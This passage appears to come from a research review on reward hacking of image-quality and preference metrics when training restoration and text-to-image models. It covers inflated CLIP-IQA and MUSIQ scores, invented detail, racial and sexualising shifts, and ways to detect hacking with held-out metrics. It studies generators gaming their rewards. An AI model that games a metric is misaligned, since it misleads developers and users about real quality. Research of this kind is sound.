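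Twelve volunteers then compared the final, MUSIQ-trained network with the one trained on human-marked targets, using a slider to switch between the two pictures. Each judged 25 pairs. On average they preferred the MUSIQ-trained network 69.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 60.2% to 79.1%). The test did not separate the effect of choosing targets from that of adding MUSIQ to the loss. Choosing targets is the safer method because it improved MUSIQ and Q-Align without worsening LPIPS.

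The gain in Q-Align also depends on which metric is in the loss. For the network trained on human-marked targets, adding MUSIQ to the loss raised Q-Align from 3.56 to 3.70, while adding PaQ-2-PiQ raised it only to 3.58. Giving more weight to a GAN's discriminator, the network that learns to recognise generated images, did not raise Q-Align. The team attributes this to the discriminator learning the current flaws of one generator rather than what people consider good quality.

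### Quality rewards for difficult images

In *Enhancing Diffusion-based Restoration Models via Difficulty-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with IQA Reward*, Xu, Chu and colleagues (2025) used DeQA to train diffusion models that brighten dark photographs or remove rain and blur. They reasoned that supervised training, which pulls each output towards its original, stops making progress on some difficult images. A quality reward might push the model in a new direction on those images, and supervised training could then bring the result closer to the original.

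The difficulty of image i is its distance from the original, divided by the largest such distance in the training batch:

$$w_i=\frac{\lVert y_i-g_i\rVert}{\max_j \lVert y_j-g_j\rVert}$$

Here y is the model's output and g is the original. The quality reward has weight w and the supervised loss has weight 1 − w. If three images have errors of 2, 5 and 10, their reward weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 1, so the hardest image receives no supervised training in that step. Difficulty is relative to the batch, so the weights stay the same if all the errors halve. The formula therefore does not guarantee the gradual return to supervised training that Xu and colleagues describe as results improve.

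The model also receives a reward at every denoising step, not only for the finished image, to keep early mistakes from accumulating. The method can include a KL penalty.

The team tested eight diffusion models on LOL-real, a collection of dark photographs with well-lit originals. As a control, they gave each model the same amount of further supervised training, concentrated on the difficult images. Seven of the models gained 0.6 to 1.0 decibels more PSNR from the quality reward than from the control. The eighth, DiffBIR, rose from 16.9 to 22.1 decibels with the reward but only to 17.4 with the control. PSNR on this task depends heavily on getting the overall brightness right, so much of DiffBIR's gain may come from better exposure. LPIPS was also better with the reward than with the control for all eight models.

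The reward also improved results on other tasks. DiffBIR's PSNR rose from 27.0 to 28.2 on average across five rain-removal datasets, and from 28.0 to 29.8 on the GoPro motion-blur dataset.

This is good evidence against reward hacking, because a model that only exploited DeQA would be unlikely to produce images closer to the originals. But the team did not ask people to judge the images, so it is less certain how much better they look.

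Using distance from the original as the reward was much less effective. It gave DiffBIR a PSNR of 18.5 on LOL-real and slightly worsened its LPIPS. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the earlier supervised training, which had already minimised a similar distance. The Q-Align reward worked almost as well as DeQA, with a PSNR of 22.0, and CLIP-IQA reached 21.5.

### Training on CLIP-IQA

CLIP-IQA had the opposite effect in *FinPercep-RM*. The paper fine-tuned three super-resolution diffusion models with reward feedback learning, which uses the metric's gradient. The table shows the results on DrealSR, a collection of real low-resolution photographs with sharper originals. The rows labelled "FinPercep-RM" use the paper's own reward, which the next subsection explains.

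| Model | Reward | LPIPS (lower is better) | MUSIQ | MANIQA | CLIP-IQA | LIQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffBIR | None | 0.452 | 65.7 | 0.629 | 0.572 | 3.89 |
| DiffBIR | CLIP-IQA | 0.465 | 64.9 | 0.612 | 0.589 | 3.76 |
| DiffBIR | FinPercep-RM | 0.428 | 67.2 | 0.648 | 0.586 | 4.09 |
| SeeSR | None | 0.317 | 65.1 | 0.605 | 0.543 | 4.13 |
| SeeSR | CLIP-IQA | 0.332 | 64.1 | 0.591 | 0.567 | 3.99 |
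| SeeSR | FinPercep-RM | 0.295 | 67.9 | 0.632 | 0.561 | 4.23 |
| DiT4SR | None | 0.365 | 65.0 | 0.627 | 0.548 | 3.96 |
| DiT4SR | CLIP-IQA | 0.378 | 63.5 | 0.608 | 0.562 | 3.81 |
| DiT4SR | FinPercep-RM | 0.342 | 67.8 | 0.651 | 0.574 | 4.19 |

All three models trained with the CLIP-IQA reward scored better on CLIP-IQA and worse on every other metric. The same happened on three further collections, though two of them lack the originals needed to compute LPIPS. The example pictures show local artefacts and an unrealistic, painterly look.

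The training method does not seem to be the cause. On another collection, *FinPercep-RM* also trained DiT4SR with GRPO and with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse outputs. Both methods raised CLIP-IQA but lowered MANIQA and LIQE. GRPO does not use the metric's gradient, yet it lowered those two scores slightly more than reward feedback learning did. This counts against the hypothesis that access to the gradient is what makes reward hacking likely, at least for this metric.

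The changes in score are small, however. MUSIQ fell by at most 1.5 points on a scale of 100. In 5 of the 12 combinations of model and collection, training on FinPercep-RM gave a higher CLIP-IQA score than training on CLIP-IQA itself. If the models had successfully exploited CLIP-IQA, training on it should have produced the highest CLIP-IQA scores, so inefficient training may explain part of the poor result.

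The contrast with Xu and colleagues' results also suggests that CLIP-IQA's effect depends on the rest of the training. They combined the reward with supervised training on original images, which penalises artefacts that CLIP-IQA misses. Their task and algorithm also differed, so the comparison doesn't show which difference was responsible.

### Why a single score can miss local damage

*FinPercep-RM* attributes the artefacts to metrics that give one score for the whole image. If a metric simply averaged the scores of 100 patches, ruining a patch that showed someone's eye, so that its score dropped from 0.8 to 0.2, would lower the average by 0.006. Making the other 99 slightly crisper, for a gain of 0.01 each, would raise the average by about 0.01, so the model would still earn a higher reward overall.

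The paper shows that CLIP-IQA and MANIQA have a similar weakness, although CLIP-IQA does not work as a plain average. Both gave nearly the same high score to an image and to a copy with subtle local distortion, while people rated the copy much lower. Because the copy was an ordinary flawed image, the metrics can fail even when training has not produced unfamiliar images.

This diagnosis is incomplete, because a metric that is insensitive to a defect does not penalise the model for it but does not reward it either. The defect must come with some other change that raises the score. One candidate is added fine detail, which several no-reference metrics tend to reward, but the experiments do not isolate its effect.

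### A reward with a defect map

The paper's solution is FinPercep-RM, a metric that estimates where the defects are before it scores a picture. It starts with CLIP-IQA's image network, which converts the picture into feature maps. A decoder network turns these into a defect map of the same size as the picture, with values from 0 for clean areas to 1 for severe damage. FinPercep-RM then multiplies the deepest feature map by a reduced copy of the defect map, which suppresses clean areas and leaves the damaged ones. A small network computes the overall score from the result.

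Training such a metric requires pictures with known local defects, which the usual rating collections lack. The team therefore built FGR-30k, a set of 30,000 synthetic examples, as follows:

1. They collected high-quality photographs from the internet and degraded them.
2. Several diffusion models restored the degraded copies, often leaving artefacts.
3. A program pasted regions of the restored copy into the original photograph. Some regions had random shapes and others followed the outlines of objects.
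4. The program compared the mixed picture with the original to compute the correct defect map. It combined pixel differences with differences in the features of DINOv3, a network trained on images without human labels.

The metric learns to reproduce the map and to rank the original first, the mixed picture second and the fully restored one last. A third training term keeps the metric's scores for originals close to CLIP-IQA's so that the scale does not drift.

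Under these labels, any departure from the original counts as a defect in proportion to its size, even a harmless one such as rearranged grass. The ranking also assumes that a restored picture is never better than its original. Chen and colleagues' study of enhanced photographs shows that this is often false, although the assumption is safer when the originals are of high quality, as these were meant to be.

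Training a generator on the finished metric from the start was unstable, with rewards that swung up and down. *FinPercep-RM* therefore introduces the metric in stages. The generator first trains on plain CLIP-IQA. The next stage adds a small decoder to the metric, trains it on FGR-30k and continues training the generator with the new version. Later stages enlarge the decoder and add trainable parts to the image network, so the reward becomes stricter as the generator improves.

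On the RealLQ250 dataset, the full method raised DiT4SR's MUSIQ score from 71.8 to 73.5. The score reached only 72.0 without staged training, and 72.1 when the defect map used pixel differences alone. Both staged training and the feature comparison therefore seem to improve quality, if MUSIQ measures it accurately.

### How independent is the evaluation?

MUSIQ, MANIQA and LIQE were held-out metrics here, but they share weaknesses with the reward. LIQE, like CLIP-IQA and FinPercep-RM, is built on CLIP. MUSIQ and MANIQA can give higher scores to over-sharpened images, and MANIQA failed the paper's test with the subtly distorted copy. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated metrics would be.

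LPIPS is a better check because it compares the output with an original, and it improved for all three models on both collections that have originals. This supports the claim that FinPercep-RM's gains are not just a new exploit, though the reward had also learned to penalise differences from originals.

In the paper's human study, people preferred DiT4SR trained with FinPercep-RM to the version without this training in 78.9% of comparisons for realism and 76.8% for fidelity. Results against SeeSR, DiffBIR and a fourth model were similar. The study left out the versions trained on CLIP-IQA, so the claim that the CLIP-IQA reward made pictures worse is supported only by the other metrics and the example pictures.

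### Sharp but false detail

A defect map helps when a picture looks wrong, but it helps less when the picture looks right and shows something that was not there. *Hallucination Score* (2025), partly from the same Samsung laboratory as the MUSIQ experiments, gives examples from existing super-resolution models. One model added a face where there had been none, and another replaced a framed photograph of a dog with a portrait of a person. Lettering on shop signs also changed.

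No-reference metrics cannot reliably catch such errors. MUSIQ, for example, scored the mangled sign above its original. Suppose a blurry house number could be a 3 or an 8, and the true number is 3. If a model produces one picture with a crisp 3 and another with an equally crisp 8, both can get the same score. If the 8 is slightly crisper, training makes the model more likely to produce it. Collecting more ratings of image quality would not help, because they don't show which number was on the house.

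The paper defines a hallucination by two rules. Anything in the output that could not plausibly fit the low-resolution input is a hallucination. Any other difference from the original counts to the extent that people would notice it as wrong, so a false letter is serious and a slightly different leaf is not. The house number falls under the second rule, since both digits fit the input and the right one can be identified only from the original.

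To measure this, the team gave the language model GPT-4o the input, the output and the original, and asked it to score hallucination from 1 (severe) to 5 (little or none). Eleven people also rated 276 outputs. GPT-4o's scores were typically about as far from the average human rating as an individual person's.

The team then scored 3,000 outputs from each of four models and computed Spearman correlations between these scores and other metrics. In the table, a positive value means a better score on the metric goes with less hallucination.

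| Metric | Correlation with the Hallucination Score |
|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.25 |
| SSIM | 0.22 |
| LPIPS | 0.17 |
| DISTS | 0.02 |
| MUSIQ | −0.23 |
| Best CLIP or DINO feature distance | 0.35 |

*Hallucination Score* describes hallucination as "orthogonal" to both fidelity and no-reference quality, though the correlations are weak rather than zero. The correlation with MUSIQ is negative for all four models, probably because a model can avoid false detail by leaving uncertain areas blurry, which MUSIQ penalises. Plain enlargement, which adds no detail, had a Hallucination Score of 4.67 and a MUSIQ score of only 19.9. A picture with little hallucination can therefore still be poor, but a reward based on MUSIQ alone would push a model slightly towards inventing detail.

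The clearest demonstration is a small experiment in the paper, in which the team fine-tuned the super-resolution model SeeSR with rewards that combined similarity to the original with a MUSIQ term. As written, that term compares the MUSIQ scores of the output and the original, but giving it more weight still raised the output's score.

| Reward for SeeSR | PSNR | LPIPS (lower is better) | MUSIQ | Hallucination Score |
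|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 | 0.319 | 68.7 | 2.99 |
| Squared error | 25.9 | 0.453 | 44.0 | 3.65 |
| Squared error and MUSIQ | 25.6 | 0.435 | 75.0 | 1.61 |
| DINO features | 23.5 | 0.251 | 62.5 | 3.91 |
| DINO features and MUSIQ | 23.0 | 0.255 | 70.3 | 3.85 |

When trained on squared error and MUSIQ together, the model beat the original SeeSR on both PSNR and MUSIQ, but its Hallucination Score fell from 2.99 to 1.61. A developer who checked only PSNR and MUSIQ would have considered this a clear success, though LPIPS did show a problem. Squared error constrains the broad shapes but only weakly constrains faint, fine texture, so the model can raise its MUSIQ score by inventing detail there.

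DINO features gave a much better result because they respond more to what an image shows. The paper has no human ratings of these trained models, so the evidence for the improvement depends on GPT-4o's judgment. The improvement also cannot be complete, since the training reduces implausible inventions but does not recover information lost from the input.

### Rewards that take the input into account

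Developers now often combine several kinds of metric. *PrismRestore* (2026) trains a model to choose a sequence of restoration steps. One part of its reward uses PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, and the other uses CLIP-IQA, MUSIQ and MANIQA. LRPO, a face-restoration method described in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), adds a reward for preserving the person's identity.

Another option is to compare the output with the damaged input, which is available even when no original exists. In *RefReward-SR*, Song, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to do this. They had people rank four versions of the same picture by whether the detail fitted the low-resolution input and whether objects looked natural. On test images, pairs of annotators agreed 84.7% of the time, and the new metric matched their judgments 85.0% of the time. MUSIQ matched them 60.9% of the time, compared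 with 74.5% in the earlier test on super-resolution results. A drop is expected when people also judge faithfulness to the input, though the two tests used different images as well.

The team then trained a super-resolution model on a reward that combined the new metric with LPIPS and DeQA, and repeated the training, leaving out one part each time.

| Reward | MUSIQ | CLIP-IQA | Q-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
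| None | 68.7 | 0.622 | 3.49 |
| All three parts | 71.7 | 0.701 | 4.16 |
| Without the input-based metric | 73.5 | 0.724 | 4.17 |
| Without LPIPS | 74.6 | 0.743 | 4.35 |
| Without DeQA | 69.0 | 0.615 | 3.53 |

Leaving out either safeguard raised all three no-reference scores, so someone choosing a model by those scores alone would have picked the least faithful one. Without the input-based metric, the pictures contained twisted structures and objects that had turned into something else. Without LPIPS, details matched the input less closely, and the LPIPS distance rose from 0.320 to 0.403.

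Song and colleagues used human comparisons as their main test because the model had trained on their own metric. Fifteen people compared results from five models on 20 images. The model trained on the full reward won 72.7% of its comparisons, and its starting model won 60.2%. The study did not include the versions with parts left out, so the account of their defects is based on the team's inspection of example pictures.

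Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OARS*, likewise report "severe reward hacking" when they trained directly on ordinary no-reference metrics, with lost fidelity and too much generated detail. Their alternative rewards improvement over the input, but demands more fidelity when the input is already good:

$$R = F\,Q_{\text{in}} + F^{\,Q_{\text{in}}/7}\,(Q_{\text{out}}-Q_{\text{in}})$$

F is fidelity from 0 to 1, and the Q values are quality scores from 1 to 5. At a fidelity of 0.8, an output that improves a poor input from 1 to 3.5 earns a reward of 3.2, far more than the input could earn unchanged. An output with the same fidelity that improves a good input from 4 to 4.5 earns 3.6, less than the 4 earned by returning the input unchanged with perfect fidelity. The reward therefore gives the model little incentive to embellish a picture that needs no repair.

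In a comparison by 27 experts on 12 images, the resulting model received 47.6% of the votes and the runner-up 27.7%. But the reward did not prevent hacking in every setup. Applying reinforcement learning directly to a model already trained for super-resolution raised MUSIQ from 68.6 to 70.6 but lowered PSNR from 22.7 to 21.3. Using reinforcement learning to train a correction on the underlying general image-editing model, then adding it to the super-resolution model, gave a higher MUSIQ of 71.4 and a PSNR of 22.4.

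The last stage of this training uses photographs without originals, so a vision-language model has to estimate F from the input and the output. That estimate can be wrong, and a generator can learn to exploit it like any other score. The model also cannot detect that a generator has restored a 3 as an 8 when the blurry input fits both digits.

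## Aesthetic and preference rewards that favour the wrong visual qualities

A text-to-image model starts from a written prompt, so there is no original photograph or damaged input to compare its output with. Developers who want better-looking pictures usually train the model with rewards that predict human taste. An aesthetic predictor scores the image alone, while a preference model scores the image together with its prompt. Both kinds of reward fail to penalise some defects, and both favour qualities that spoil pictures when training exaggerates them.

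### How the rewards learn

The LAION aesthetic predictor is a linear formula that turns CLIP's vector for an image into a rating of its appeal. CLIP and BLIP are networks trained on images and text. ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 are preference models. The table combines descriptions from *Follow-Your-Preference++* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) and *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

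| Model | Starting network | Human data | How people chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | BLIP | 137,000 preference samples | Annotators rated images for fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked them |
| PickScore | CLIP | Over 500,000 images | Anonymous users of a web app wrote prompts and picked the image they preferred |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 798,000 choices on 433,000 pairs | Annotators ranked images from ten generators, putting image quality before fit to the prompt |

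All three learn to score an image and its prompt so that the Bradley–Terry model described earlier best fits the recorded choices. If people pick the brighter of two pictures 60% of the time, its score should be higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the network's score keeps rising linearly with brightness, ten such steps add 4.1. The model then predicts that 98% of people would prefer the brightest picture to the first, even if no rater ever saw a picture that bright. Training can correct this only if the data include pictures that people rejected for being too bright.

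### Different rewards, similar defects

Hong and colleagues, whose Janus-Pro experiments produced the duplicated limbs and warped tennis rackets described earlier, compared rewards with different purposes. HPSv2 predicted human preference. Grounding DINO, an object detector, checked for the objects in the prompt. ORM, a fine-tuned language model that accepts images, checked whether the picture matched the prompt. A fourth run combined HPSv2 with Grounding DINO. The full runs lasted about 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and the team tracked several other metrics that it did not use for training.

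Each reward mainly improved the scores closest to it. Grounding DINO and ORM led to simpler scenes built around the named objects, with lower aesthetic, preference and DeQA scores. HPSv2 raised the aesthetic score, but the pictures matched their prompts less well, and the metrics began to collapse soon after step 1,200. The match to the prompt may have weakened partly because the annotators were told to put image quality first.

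All four runs also produced malformed bodies and objects, such as a human body merged with a bear's head, partly because the rewards often fail to penalise such flaws. The team tested this on 202 pairs of clean and flawed images. HPSv2 scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, about what guessing would give, and the LAION predictor did so in only 84. ImageReward did best of the existing rewards, with 133 correct and 7 ties. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs and ORM did so in 149, because an object detector still identifies a chair with a twisted leg as a chair.

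As with the local damage in super-resolution, an extra arm is probably a side effect of other changes that raise the score. *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning* (Passaro, Ruscio and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this. The team trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv2.1, a later release of HPSv2, with five training methods, four of which reached almost the same score, about 0.365. Of these four, one often produced unnatural images, two sometimes gave animals human-like faces, and the team's own method produced natural-looking images. The examples are the team's own selection, but they suggest that a high HPSv2.1 score does not require the unnatural features. These defects therefore fit the description of gaming, because the generator raises its score in a way that the raters never endorsed.

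Combining rewards helped Hong and colleagues only partly. Training on HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together gave steadier, more moderate gains, and the detector kept the named objects in the picture. But HPSv2 still rewarded over-saturated colours, and neither reward reliably penalised malformed objects, so both problems remained.

### ArtifactReward

The team's remedy, ArtifactReward, adds the missing penalty. It asks Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts, and uses the probabilities of the two possible answers:

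$$R=\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

If "no" has a probability of 0.6 and "yes" 0.2, the reward is 0.75. The team used a program to improve the question, with about 200 labelled images, and did not retrain the model. The program collected examples that the model misjudged with the current question, had a language model suggest better wordings, and kept the versions that best separated clean images from flawed ones. One resulting question tells the model to focus on lighting, object placement and blending errors, and to disregard deliberate surrealism.

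ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs and tied in 2, for an accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.68 for ImageReward. If the program had tuned the question on the same pairs, 0.80 would overstate how well ArtifactReward works on new images.

Testing whether it improves training is more useful. The table shows how GPT-4o scored versions of Janus-Pro with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the WISE benchmark.

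| Training reward | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPSv2 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| Grounding DINO and ArtifactReward | 0.555 | 0.507 | 0.630 | 0.547 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.506 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
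| ORM and ArtifactReward | 0.560 | 0.510 | 0.636 | 0.584 |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| All three except ORM | 0.577 | 0.521 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

Adding ArtifactReward improved realism in every case. The effect of training on HPSv2 alone can depend on how good the generator already is. It improved realism for the small model, whose images were poor to begin with, but reduced it for the larger model, even though the larger model's aesthetic score rose.

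An AI judge gave these marks, and it may miss some of the same defects that ArtifactReward misses. On a second benchmark with different AI judges, adding ArtifactReward to HPSv2 and Grounding DINO raised the perception score only from 0.448 to 0.449.

### Brightness, colour and crowded detail

Over-saturation has a different cause from the extra limbs. The best measurements of it come from inpainting, in which a model fills a masked part of an image to match a prompt. *Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan et al., 2025) used two inpainting models, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill, to produce 16 versions of each picture. A reward model picked the best and worst versions, and direct preference optimisation then trained the inpainting model to favour the best over the worst.

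Training on HPSv2's choices led to pictures with bright light, vivid colours and crowded detail, while training on PickScore's choices led to dimmer, plainer pictures with muted colours. In the 2026 extension of this work, Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4 score the results for three qualities, and interpreted higher scores to mean that the images were brighter, more complex and more vivid.

| Inpainting model | Reward model | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
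|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | HPSv2 | 79.2 | 83.0 | 81.3 |
| BrushNet | PickScore | 73.5 | 75.0 | 70.6 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | HPSv2 | 76.6 | 74.5 | 71.0 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | PickScore | 76.1 | 73.5 | 69.8 |

The gap is large for BrushNet but only about one point for FLUX.1 Fill. A second AI judge, Qwen3-VL, produced the same ranking with smaller gaps.

To find the source of the difference, the team had GPT-4 score 1,000 image pairs from each reward model's training data. In HPSv2's data, the images that people chose scored higher than the rejected ones by 1.4 points for brightness, 3.6 for composition and 4.1 for colour. In PickScore's data, the differences were 0.0, 0.2 and −0.2. HPSv2 therefore reproduces a pattern in its human data when it rewards a generator for brighter images.

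The explanation fits PickScore less well. Its raters were close to neutral, so the data do not show a preference for dim, muted pictures. PickScore's results may look muted mainly in comparison with HPSv2's, or the network may have learned a bias that these three scores do not capture.

Averaging rewards that pull in different directions can cancel their opposite biases, but not the biases they share. Yuan and colleagues averaged the rankings of nine reward models, and the resulting pictures had brightness, composition and colour scores between those of pictures made with HPSv2 and with PickScore. They concluded that this ensemble still suffered from reward hacking, and that a recalibrated version amplified the shared biases. They offset those biases by giving more weight to two models that measure how well the image matches the prompt.

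### Unrequested people and a drift towards illustration

Optimising for a preference model can also change what is in the picture. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a preference model on about 800,000 human comparisons. It scores a diffusion model's compressed version of an image, which saves the computation needed to decode it into pixels. They then used it as the reward to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a faster variant of Flow-GRPO.

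At first, the reward and the held-out PickScore rose together, but later PickScore stalled or fell while the reward levelled off or fluctuated. By step 780, the generator sometimes added people to scenes whose prompts did not mention any. When the prompt did not ask for a photograph, its pictures drifted towards anime or illustration.

The team noticed that the reward model gave higher scores to images with people in them, so adding people is a direct response to the reward. The model also tended to score an attractive picture with small departures from the prompt above a plainer one that followed it exactly. It is less clear whether the raters also preferred images with people. If people appeared more often in the images they chose than in those they rejected, the reward model learned the bias from the raters, as HPSv2 did with colour; otherwise, the reward model introduced it. Either way,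 the result fails the user, because the reward model receives the prompt and should penalise content that does not fit it. The paper gives examples of both scoring tendencies but does not count how often they occur.

### Demographic and sexualising shifts

Abdel Magid and colleagues measured how the people shown in the images changed. They left the generators unchanged and adjusted only the starting noise to raise the reward, as in the earlier experiments on single images. The three generators produce an image in one step, so the search takes little compute.

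One set of prompts described ordinary activities, such as a woman holding a mobile phone. On these prompts, raising PickScore increased the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe by 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male ones. With one of the generators, the share rose by 25 points. Bare skin other than the face, measured as a share of the visible person, increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

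Another test used prompts that specified neither race nor gender, such as "a photo of a doctor". The team searched for starting noise that made the generator show a doctor from a particular group, and then raised the reward. A classifier compared each result with photographs of people who had reported their own race and gender. The table shows how often a subject first classified as non-White was later classified as White.

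| Reward | Non-White subjects reclassified as White (%) |
|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 89.2 |
| ImageReward | 76.1 |
| CLIP | 36.2 |

Subjects first classified as White nearly always stayed White. Raising ImageReward also changed more than 39% of the women into men, according to the same classifier.

Non-White subjects kept their classification more often when the team lowered the reward instead of raising it, so the direction of change depends at least partly on the reward. Any disturbance might also have returned the picture to the generator's usual output, because the team had to search for the starting noise.

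The bias also appears in ordinary scoring. When images differed mainly in the subject's race or gender, HPSv2 and ImageReward generally ranked White subjects highest and Asian subjects lowest, even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest". For prompts about occupations, the reward models tended to score men higher in male-dominated jobs and women higher in female-dominated ones, in line with US employment statistics.

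A generator that changes a doctor's race is therefore following the reward's existing ranking, not exploiting a failure on unfamiliar images. The raters may account for part of this ranking, since an earlier analysis cited in the paper found gender and racial preferences in the data behind HPSv2 and PickScore. But CLIP shows a weaker form of the same shift without any training on preferences, so the raters cannot be the only cause. HPSv2 and PickScore both started from CLIP and probably inherited some of its associations.

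If the race of the person shown affects the reward, this is a failure for anyone who wants a picture of a doctor, even though no exploit is involved, because the intended objective was image quality, which does not depend on race.

### JPEG compressibility as a contrasting case

A reward can also push a generator towards less detail. JPEG compression divides an image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks, expresses each block as a sum of striped patterns, and rounds each pattern's strength to a multiple of a step size, which is larger for finer patterns. At quality 75, the standard table for brightness uses a step of 8 for a block's average level and 50 for its finest pattern. If the finest pattern has a strength of 20, it rounds to zero and disappears, adding 400 to the squared error. Rounding changes the average level by at most 4, which adds no more than 16.

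Following an experiment by Clark and colleagues, Passaro and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to reduce the difference between an image and its JPEG copy at this quality. The simplest way to increase this reward is to remove the faint, fine texture that compression would otherwise destroy. A generator that smooths fur or foliage therefore fully satisfies the reward, and its output might suit a developer who wanted smaller files.

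Even this reward could be gamed. If the finest pattern has a strength of exactly 50, rounding leaves it unchanged. An image already compressed with JPEG therefore loses almost nothing when it is compressed again at the same setting, however detailed it is. A generator could in principle learn to add texture that matches the rounding steps, which would raise the score without making the image simpler.

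The team compared training methods on images whose JPEG errors differed by at most 4%, and in the selected examples some methods kept more of the subject's detail than others. Images with similar scores can therefore differ in how much of the picture is lost. Abdel Magid and colleagues used the opposite reward, which maximises the strength of high-frequency patterns, as a baseline in their noise experiments. Neither reward includes any human judgment, so the formula alone determines whether training adds or removes fine detail.

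### If people prefer vivid pictures, is anything hacked?

HPSv2's bias towards vivid colour can be defended as a reflection of human preference. The images that people chose in its training data were more vivid and more intricate, and Yuan and colleagues report that HPSv2's rankings matched volunteers' choices on 82% of 500 pairs of inpainted images. On this view, a generator trained on HPSv2 produces what people prefer, and critics who find the results garish are putting their own taste above that of the raters. GPT-4o's aesthetic scores for Janus-Pro, which rose sharply under HPSv2, seem to support this.

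The defence assumes that people chose those images for their colour, but HPSv2's annotators compared the outputs of ten generators, whose images differed in many ways. If the better generators also used stronger colours, people could have chosen their images for sharper objects or better faces, and HPSv2 would have learned colour as a shortcut. GPT-4's comparison of chosen and rejected images cannot separate the two explanations, but showing people the same picture at several levels of saturation would.

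The more striking picture has an advantage in a side-by-side comparison, but even a real preference for colour may fade when someone lives with the picture or sees a hundred others in the same style. This is plausible but unproven, because the datasets used to train these reward models record immediate choices. There is better evidence that such comparisons miss repetition, since someone who judges only one image from each model cannot notice that a model's images have become more alike. In Passaro and colleagues' experiment, the average difference between images made from the same prompt fell from 0.121 before training on HPSv2.1 to between 0.071 and 0.099 for the four methods that reached the target score.

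Average preference scores also hide disagreement between people. If 60% of people prefer the vivid version of an image and 40% the muted one, a generator that maximises the predicted score will produce the vivid version every time, and the rest will always get the version they like less. When Liu and colleagues compared their latent reward model with existing ones on four collections of comparisons, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 matched the human choice 65%, 69% and 70% of the time on average, respectively. Some of the mismatches are model errors, but some must reflect differences in taste. The contrast between HPSv2's and PickScore's data is another reason not to generalise about what people prefer, although the two groups of raters also saw different images.

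The strongest objection is that training goes beyond the range of images that raters compared. Adding colour can improve a dull picture but spoil one that is already bright. Shen and colleagues found that FLUX.1 Fill, which tends to produce plain pictures, produced good-looking ones after training on preferences from HPSv2. BrushNet's pictures were already vibrant, and the same reward made them too bright, too intricate and unnaturally colourful. GPT-4's overall scores fit this pattern. Training with HPSv2 raised FLUX.1 Fill's score from 83.9 to 84.7, slightly more than PickScore did, but raised BrushNet's only from 79.4 to 79.9, while PickScore raised it to 82.7.

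The same turning point appeared as training on HPSv2 continued. When Shen and colleagues increased the number of candidate pictures or training examples, scores from HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and the LAION predictor improved, but GPT-4's scores fell markedly in the later stages. GPT-4 is an imperfect judge, since it agreed with volunteers on 86% of the 500 pairs, only slightly more often than HPSv2 did. But human judgments in Singh and colleagues' study showed a similar reversal between mild and heavy editing.

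The generator can at first satisfy a colour preference that people really have, and later exploit the lack of ratings for extreme images. The reward's formula stays the same, so researchers cannot tell from the score alone when this change happens.

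## Detecting and limiting reward hacking of image metrics

During reward hacking, the metric used for training keeps rising while held-out metrics or human preference level off or fall. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) recorded this pattern in *GRPO-Guard* when they trained text-to-image models with Flow-GRPO. They compared each reward with a "gold score" that combined several preference models, including HPSv2 and ImageReward. The reward kept rising while the gold score fell steadily, and the images lost variety, detail and agreement with their prompts.

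A developer can watch the two curves and stop training when the held-out metric peaks. But this uses the held-out metric to choose the model, so its score at the peak is too high. Suppose 20 saved versions of a model are equally good and the metric's errors are random. The best score will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations of that error above the true value. A fair final score must come from images or a metric that played no part in the choice.

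Held-out metrics may also share the reward's biases. Several learned no-reference metrics give higher scores for extra sharpness, so training on one can raise the others without improving the pictures. Adding more metrics of the same kind does not help much. In *ATune*, all the held-out metrics still tended to score the sharper edit higher.

A held-out metric is a better check when it comes from a different family than the reward. In image restoration, this usually means checking a no-reference reward with a full-reference metric. A fall in the full-reference score does not prove hacking, because these metrics also penalise restorations that improve on a flawed reference image, so someone has to look at the images when the two metrics disagree.

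### Testing with people

Yu and colleagues argue that human judgment should guide the evaluation of images made for people to look at. They accept that human tests are slow and expensive, and that taste varies between people, between cultures and over time. They propose making these tests reproducible and comparable across studies. They also want separate criteria for fields such as medical imaging and remote sensing.

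An average preference can hide a serious failure. If a test set is 90% photographs and 10% images with text, and people prefer the new model on 60% of the photographs but only 20% of the images with text, the overall preference is still 56%. Evaluators should therefore report results by type of scene. For restoration, viewers also need to see the damaged input, or they may favor attractive detail that contradicts it.

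Zheng and Zheng (2026), in *Perceptual Weight Space Programming for Diffusion Super-Resolution*, propose a protocol with most of these features. In their plan, a language model edits a few weights of an existing super-resolution model, using MUSIQ and CLIP-IQA as feedback. It may try 1,020 edits, and the system keeps an edit only if it meets conditions that the developers set beforehand on separate images:

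- The average feedback score rises by at least 0.02 standardised units.
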